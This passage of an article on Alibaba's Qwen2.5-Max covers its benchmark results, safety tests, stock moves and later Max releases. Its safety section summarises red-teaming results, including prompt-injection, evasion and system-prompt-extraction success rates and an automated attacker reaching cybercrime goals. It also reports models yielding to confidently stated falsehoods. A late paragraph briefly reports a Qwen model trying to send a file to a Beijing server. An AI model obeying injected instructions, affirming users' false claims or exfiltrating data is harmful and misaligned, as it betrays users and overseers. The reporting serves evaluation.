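Max did much worse than V3 on the leaderboard of Aider, an open-source tool for editing code with a language model. Max solved 49 of the test's 225 difficult exercises, which cover six programming languages, for a score of 21.8%. A preview of DeepSeek-V3 had solved 109, or 48.4%, in December 2024, a score Willison noted was second only to o1's. The standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, so the 26.6-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

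Wizwand's *Code Editing on Aider-Polyglot*, a collection of published results, lists scores of 53.3% for R1, 49.6% for V3, 45.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16.0% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Max's score was closer to GPT-4o's than to those of the other models Alibaba had compared it with. The leading score rose to 64.9% in late February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Willison's (2025) *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*.

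How could the same model rank first in coding on Chatbot Arena? The two rankings measure different things. An Arena user reads two answers and chooses one, often without running the code. On Aider, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it, an exercise goes like this:

1. The model receives a task and the files to change. It must keep the existing function names and use only standard libraries.
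2. It writes its changes in a prescribed format, and Aider applies them to the files.
3. Aider runs a set of automatic tests on the program.
4. If any test fails, the model sees the error messages and gets one more attempt. The exercise counts as solved only if every test then passes.

The Aider test gives no credit for a good explanation, and a model can fail a whole exercise because of a single mistake. Even correct code fails if Aider can't apply the edit. Steel.dev's *Aider*, which republishes the leaderboard, describes the test as measuring how reliably a model follows instructions and edits files, more than how well it writes code from scratch.

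That may explain much of Max's low score. On LiveCodeBench, where models write complete solutions to contest problems, Alibaba reported scores for Max and V3 within about a point of each other. If Max were simply weak at programming, it should have trailed there too. It more likely had trouble editing existing files, following the required format or using some of the six languages, but the overall percentage can't separate these causes.

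*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the criticism of Chatbot Arena that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform on long tasks with many steps. The paper offers no new experiment to support this, but Max's two coding results are what one would expect if it were right. For a developer choosing a model to work on an existing program, the Aider score was the more useful of the two.

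### Safety tests

At least two companies tested the model's safety in the months after its release. Protect AI, which sells security tools for AI systems, ran its product Recon on the January snapshot. Its *Qwen2.5-Max Vulnerability Assessment* (2025) reports the use of more than 400 prompts designed to make the model break its rules or reveal its hidden instructions. Of these, 140 succeeded, and Protect AI classed more than 94 of those as critical or high in severity. The company gave the model a risk score of 35 out of 100, near the lower end of its "medium" band.

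The company ran the same prompts on DeepSeek-V3-0324, an update that DeepSeek had released in March:

| Type of attack | Success against Qwen2.5-Max | Success against DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that override the model's own) | 47% | 77% |
| Evasion (disguising a forbidden request) | 39.4% | 69.2% |

(Protect AI also wrote that prompt injection made up nearly 48% of all successful attacks, which TechRepublic's *Benchmarks Find ‘DeepSeek-V3-0324 Is More Vulnerable Than Qwen2.5-Max’* repeated. It probably meant the success rate within that category, as in the table.)

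Max was clearly the harder of the two to attack, but it was not secure. In a separate test, a language model generated attacks on Max and adapted them to a given goal. It succeeded with four of the five cybercrime goals that Protect AI's staff had set. The company had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, since the report advertised its tool. That interest casts less doubt on the comparison between the two models, because both faced the same prompts. The comparison doesn't cover the December version of V3 that Alibaba had named in January.

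*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a study from the French company Giskard, tested more ordinary risks. It put questions in English, French and Spanish to 17 models, none of them reasoning models. Three of the 17 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judged most of the answers, by majority vote. One experiment presented false claims, such as conspiracy theories and medical myths, in either a doubtful or a confident tone. Max was significantly worse at rejecting them when the user sounded confident (p = 0.0001). So were nine other models, including V3 and GPT-4o, while the Claude models showed no significant effect. The p-value means that chance is a very unlikely explanation for Max's result, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Across the models, accuracy fell by up to 15%.

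In another experiment, Le Jeune and colleagues told the models to keep their answers short. This made 11 of the 17 significantly more likely to repeat misinformation, but it had no significant effect on Max or the December version of V3. This doesn't show that Max was accurate, because a model that did equally badly with and without the instruction would get the same result. When users described a harmful habit, such as extreme dieting, and seemed to want approval, the share of safe answers ranged from 70% to nearly 100% across the 17 models.

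## What followed: share prices, rival releases and later Max models

Alibaba's shares closed 6.7% higher in New York on Tuesday 28 January 2025. They were up a further 2.7% before the market opened the next day, McMillan reported in *Alibaba Says It Has an Answer to DeepSeek* (2025). Tuesday's trading began at 10:30 p.m. Chinese time, around or after the release of Qwen2.5-Max, so the announcement could have caused part of the gain.

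### Investors and the February rally

Other events also moved Alibaba's shares that week. Investors were revaluing Chinese AI companies because of DeepSeek, and Alibaba had gained 1.2% in Hong Kong on Tuesday morning, before the announcement. In New York, Nvidia was recovering part of Monday's loss. Alibaba had also released Qwen2.5-VL the day before the announcement. Hong Kong's market then closed for the rest of the week, so investors there could not confirm or correct the New York price.

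The rally had also started earlier. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares reached their low for the year on 13 January, a week before R1 came out. By 12 February they had risen 46%, adding nearly $87 billion to the company's value, according to *Alibaba shares surge to highest since 2022 on AI rally* (Bloomberg, via Fortune, 2025). Even if the model caused the whole 6.7% rise on 28 January, the shares still rose about 37% over the other days (1.46 / 1.067 ≈ 1.37).

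The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology companies listed in Hong Kong, rose 25% over the same period. Alibaba's shares therefore outperformed the sector by about 17% (1.46 / 1.25 ≈ 1.17), and Qwen2.5-Max may have contributed to the difference. Bloomberg counted the model's benchmark scores among the first results of Alibaba's AI effort, but wrote that optimism about the effort had grown after DeepSeek's success. A deal with Apple also helped. On 13 February the Chinese outlet Yicai reported that Alibaba had confirmed it was working with Apple on AI features for China, and the shares rose by as much as 9.2%.

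By 20 February Alibaba had gained about $100 billion in market value since the start of the year, according to *Alibaba surges as comeback for Jack Ma’s empire takes hold* (2025), a Bloomberg article published by Fortune. Politics was one reason. On 17 February Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma attended a televised meeting with President Xi Jinping. Ma had largely disappeared from public view after the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, in 2020. Investors saw the meeting as a sign that Beijing was ready to support private companies, according to Gordon's *China tech firms like Alibaba and Lenovo are rallying on DeepSeek hype* (2025).

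Three days later Alibaba reported that its cloud revenue had grown 13% in the last quarter of 2024, to $4.3 billion. Analysts had expected growth of 9.7%. The quarter ended before Qwen2.5-Max came out, so none of the growth came from selling it. On the same day Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said Alibaba would spend more on AI infrastructure in the next three years than it had in the past decade. The shares rose by as much as 11% in New York that Thursday. They rose 14.5% in Hong Kong on Friday, the first full session there after the results.

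The meeting, the results and the spending pledge can explain why the rally continued, but most of the $100 billion gain came before them. The pledge was also not obviously good news for shareholders. Wu conceded that how to earn money from AI models was "not necessarily clear to anybody today". JPMorgan's analysts had reported the same worry among investors a week earlier, and Bloomberg described Chinese customers as unwilling to pay for AI services.

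### Rivals turn to open models

Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, changed its policy in the second week of February, announcing that it would open-source its models and make its chatbot, Ernie Bot, free. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told analysts that the company had learned from DeepSeek that "open-sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption". Baidu's shares fell 7.6% in the week of its results.

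Gordon reported that hundreds of other companies built DeepSeek's models into their own products. The computer maker Lenovo added one to its AI assistant, Xiaotian. Because DeepSeek had published the models' weights, these companies did not depend on its servers. Qwen2.5-Max was available only through Alibaba. There is no evidence that the release of Qwen2.5-Max influenced Baidu or Lenovo.

By July several Chinese companies were competing to offer the best open model. Willison (2025) listed that month's releases from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI), and called the line-up "truly impressive". Alibaba used the Apache 2.0 licence, Z.ai used the similarly permissive MIT licence, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence. Alibaba had invested in both startups but also competed with them. Less than two weeks after Kimi K2 came out, Alibaba began releasing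 three stronger open models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*.

### The promise to open Qwen2.5-Max

Alibaba briefly seemed likely to publish Qwen2.5-Max as well. In late February 2025 the Qwen team introduced QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max. In the blog post introducing it, the team wrote that an Apache 2.0 release of QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max was "planned soon". That licence would have allowed other companies to sell access to Qwen2.5-Max.

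The team had QwQ-Max-Preview write the post containing the promise and published the model's chain of thought with it. The chain of thought includes a summary of what the team wanted the post to cover. That summary lists an open release under Apache 2.0, with QwQ-Max and smaller models such as QwQ-32B as candidates, but mentions Qwen2.5-Max only as the foundation of the new model. QwQ-Max-Preview may therefore have added Qwen2.5-Max to the promise on its own, without anyone correcting it, though this is a guess because the post doesn't include the team's instructions. Either way, the Qwen team published the promise under its own name.

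Alibaba did not keep its promise to release the weights of Qwen2.5-Max. When Qwen published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it described this in the model card as the first open release of a Max-class model. That rules out an earlier release of Qwen2.5-Max, and probably of QwQ-Max. On 26 November 2026 Artificial Analysis still listed the weights of Qwen2.5-Max as unavailable and its size as undisclosed. Alibaba Cloud was still selling the January 2025 snapshot through its API in December 2025. In its price list for mainland China, "qwen-max" still referred to the September 2024 model, so customers there had to request Qwen2.5-Max by its date or use the name "qwen-max-latest".

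### From QwQ-32B to Qwen3.7-Max

Alibaba published the weights of QwQ-32B in March 2025, and its shares jumped again. The model had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, so companies could run it on much less hardware.

In April Alibaba published the first Qwen3 models, also with open weights. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* gives an open Alibaba model of 28 April a score of 138 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 133.4 for Qwen2.5-Max and 139.7 for R1. Three months after Qwen2.5-Max came out, developers could download an Alibaba model that was probably better, and that came close to R1. They therefore lost little capability because of the unfulfilled promise. Researchers lost more, because they still can't study how Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Max or check the scores of its base model.

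The table shows the main releases in the Max line:

| Model | Release | Weights | Total parameters | Active parameters | Price per million tokens, input / output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $1.60 / $6.40 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | Over 1 trillion | Undisclosed | $1.20 / $6.00 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $2.50 / $7.50 |
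| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, with restrictions | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | $2.00 / $6.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | $1.50 / $4.50 |

(The price for Qwen3-Max is that of its reasoning version, for requests of up to 32,000 tokens.)

Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, against just over 20 trillion for Qwen2.5-Max. The Decoder reported that, according to Alibaba, training the new base model was 30% more efficient than training its predecessor. Since Alibaba has never disclosed what Qwen2.5-Max cost to train, this figure doesn't show the cost of either model.

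On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3-Max scores 142, slightly above R1 but slightly below an open reasoning model that Alibaba had released two months earlier (143). The open model also led on GPQA Diamond, by 80% to 73%. It probably did better because the first version of Qwen3-Max answered directly, without reasoning first. In January 2026 Alibaba added a reasoning version, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which it also kept closed. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Qwen3-Max-Thinking ahead of the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 on tasks that require a model to act as an agent, but behind its other peers.

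Qwen3.7-Max did better, ranking highest among Chinese models in May 2026 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It scored 56.6, just behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2. It also had the lowest hallucination rate of the leading models on a test of factual knowledge, at 23%, partly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. Alibaba did not release the model's weights or disclose its number of parameters, and had begun charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. DeepLearning.AI linked these decisions to changes in the Qwen team's leadership and concluded that Alibaba now prioritized revenue from its best models over reach.

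### Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max

In the summer of 2026 Alibaba reversed that policy. Days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest and strongest model with open weights, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai. It opened the API at the start of August and promised the weights for the following week, The Decoder reported. The cloud company Vultr's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* dates the release of the weights to 12 August.

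As in January 2025, Alibaba could not have trained the model in the days after a rival's release, though a company can decide to publish weights at short notice. In *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, DeepLearning.AI called Alibaba's release an answer to Kimi K3. The dates fit that description, but they would also fit a plan Alibaba had made earlier.

The release made Alibaba competitive among open models again without giving it the lead. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on a revised version of the Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max and 60 for Kimi K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also scored 60 when it came out on 14 August. Although Alibaba charged little per token, Qwen3.8-Max used so many tokens that an average task cost $1.13, compared with $0.86 for Kimi K3. Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong and 4.5% in premarket trading in New York after the launch, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest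 AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026).

The Qwen3.8-Max model card disclosed the kind of technical details that Alibaba had withheld for Qwen2.5-Max. In each MoE layer, a router picks 10 of 512 experts for each token, in addition to one shared expert. About 4% of the model's parameters are active for each token, compared with 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3. The downloadable version handles only text, and users can't turn off its reasoning. Alibaba's API also accepts images and video, and lets users turn reasoning off.

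Three months later Alibaba went back to closed weights with Qwen4-Max, which has no open licence. It opened a limited preview of the model on 11 November 2026 and general access on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba said it would soon release smaller models in the series, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

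Qwen4-Max has as many main parameters as its predecessor but uses only 71 billion parameters per token. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a further 328 billion parameters that work like a cache of frequently repeated calculations. Alibaba also redesigned the attention mechanism to skip parts of a long text that don't matter for the answer.

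These changes and lower prices cut the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test of office work by 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. Qwen4-Max needed 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task, and Alibaba cut input and output prices by 25%. With 30% fewer tokens, these two savings would reduce the cost by 47.5% (1 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.475). Alibaba also cut the price of cached input by 70%, which helps to explain the rest of the fall. Cached input is text that the model has already processed in an earlier request, and an agent sends a lot of it because it resends the history of its task at every step. Qwen4-Max costs less per token than Qwen2.5-Max did, although a reasoning model usually writes more tokens to answer the same question.

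Alibaba's claims for Qwen4-Max resembled those of January 2025. The company said the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, found the results in Alibaba's own charts more mixed. Qwen4-Max narrowly led Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding test DeepSWE, by 75.7 to 74.2. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work through a command line, Kimi K3.1 reached 67.2 and Opus 5.5 reached 59.6, while Alibaba's model managed only 48.5. Qwen4-Max led four of the 16 published benchmarks, according to a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

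This announcement covered safety, unlike the one for Qwen2.5-Max. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks, and had trained it not to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A month earlier, the Canadian AI company Cohere had said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

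### Why Alibaba opens some models and closes others

Wu made the case for open models in February 2025, telling analysts that it is "only natural" for developers who build a service on Qwen to run it on Alibaba Cloud, because it runs most efficiently there. By August 2026 Alibaba counted more than 460 Qwen models, 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models made by others, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). These figures show Qwen's reach but don't measure income, because a developer can download a model many times without becoming a customer, or run it on another company's cloud.

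That second possibility is the main commercial argument for keeping a large model closed. Alibaba has to recover the cost of training a model as well as running it. A cloud company that downloads the weights only has to cover the running costs, so it can charge less for the same model.

The risk is greatest for the largest models, because few users can run them at home. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up 2.4 terabytes, equal to the combined memory of 30 Nvidia H100 chips. Most of its users will therefore pay a company to run it, and Alibaba wants their business. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released two days after the Max weights, can run on a good personal computer. Many of its users would never have paid for an API, so Alibaba loses less by giving it away.

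The licence for Qwen3.8-Max was a compromise between these two policies. A company that sells access to the model, or sells an AI assistant for coding or office work, needs a separate agreement with Alibaba once its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the model's name. A company of any size can use the model internally without a separate agreement.

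eWeek argued that under these terms every truly successful business would end up paying Alibaba. That seems too strong. A bank that runs the model for its own staff owes nothing, and neither does the maker of a single-purpose tool such as a translator. The restriction applies mainly to Alibaba's competitors. Qwen's licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next makes this explicit, since it gives Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples of the assistants it means. It also has no $50 million threshold, so even a small company needs Alibaba's permission before it can sell access to that model.
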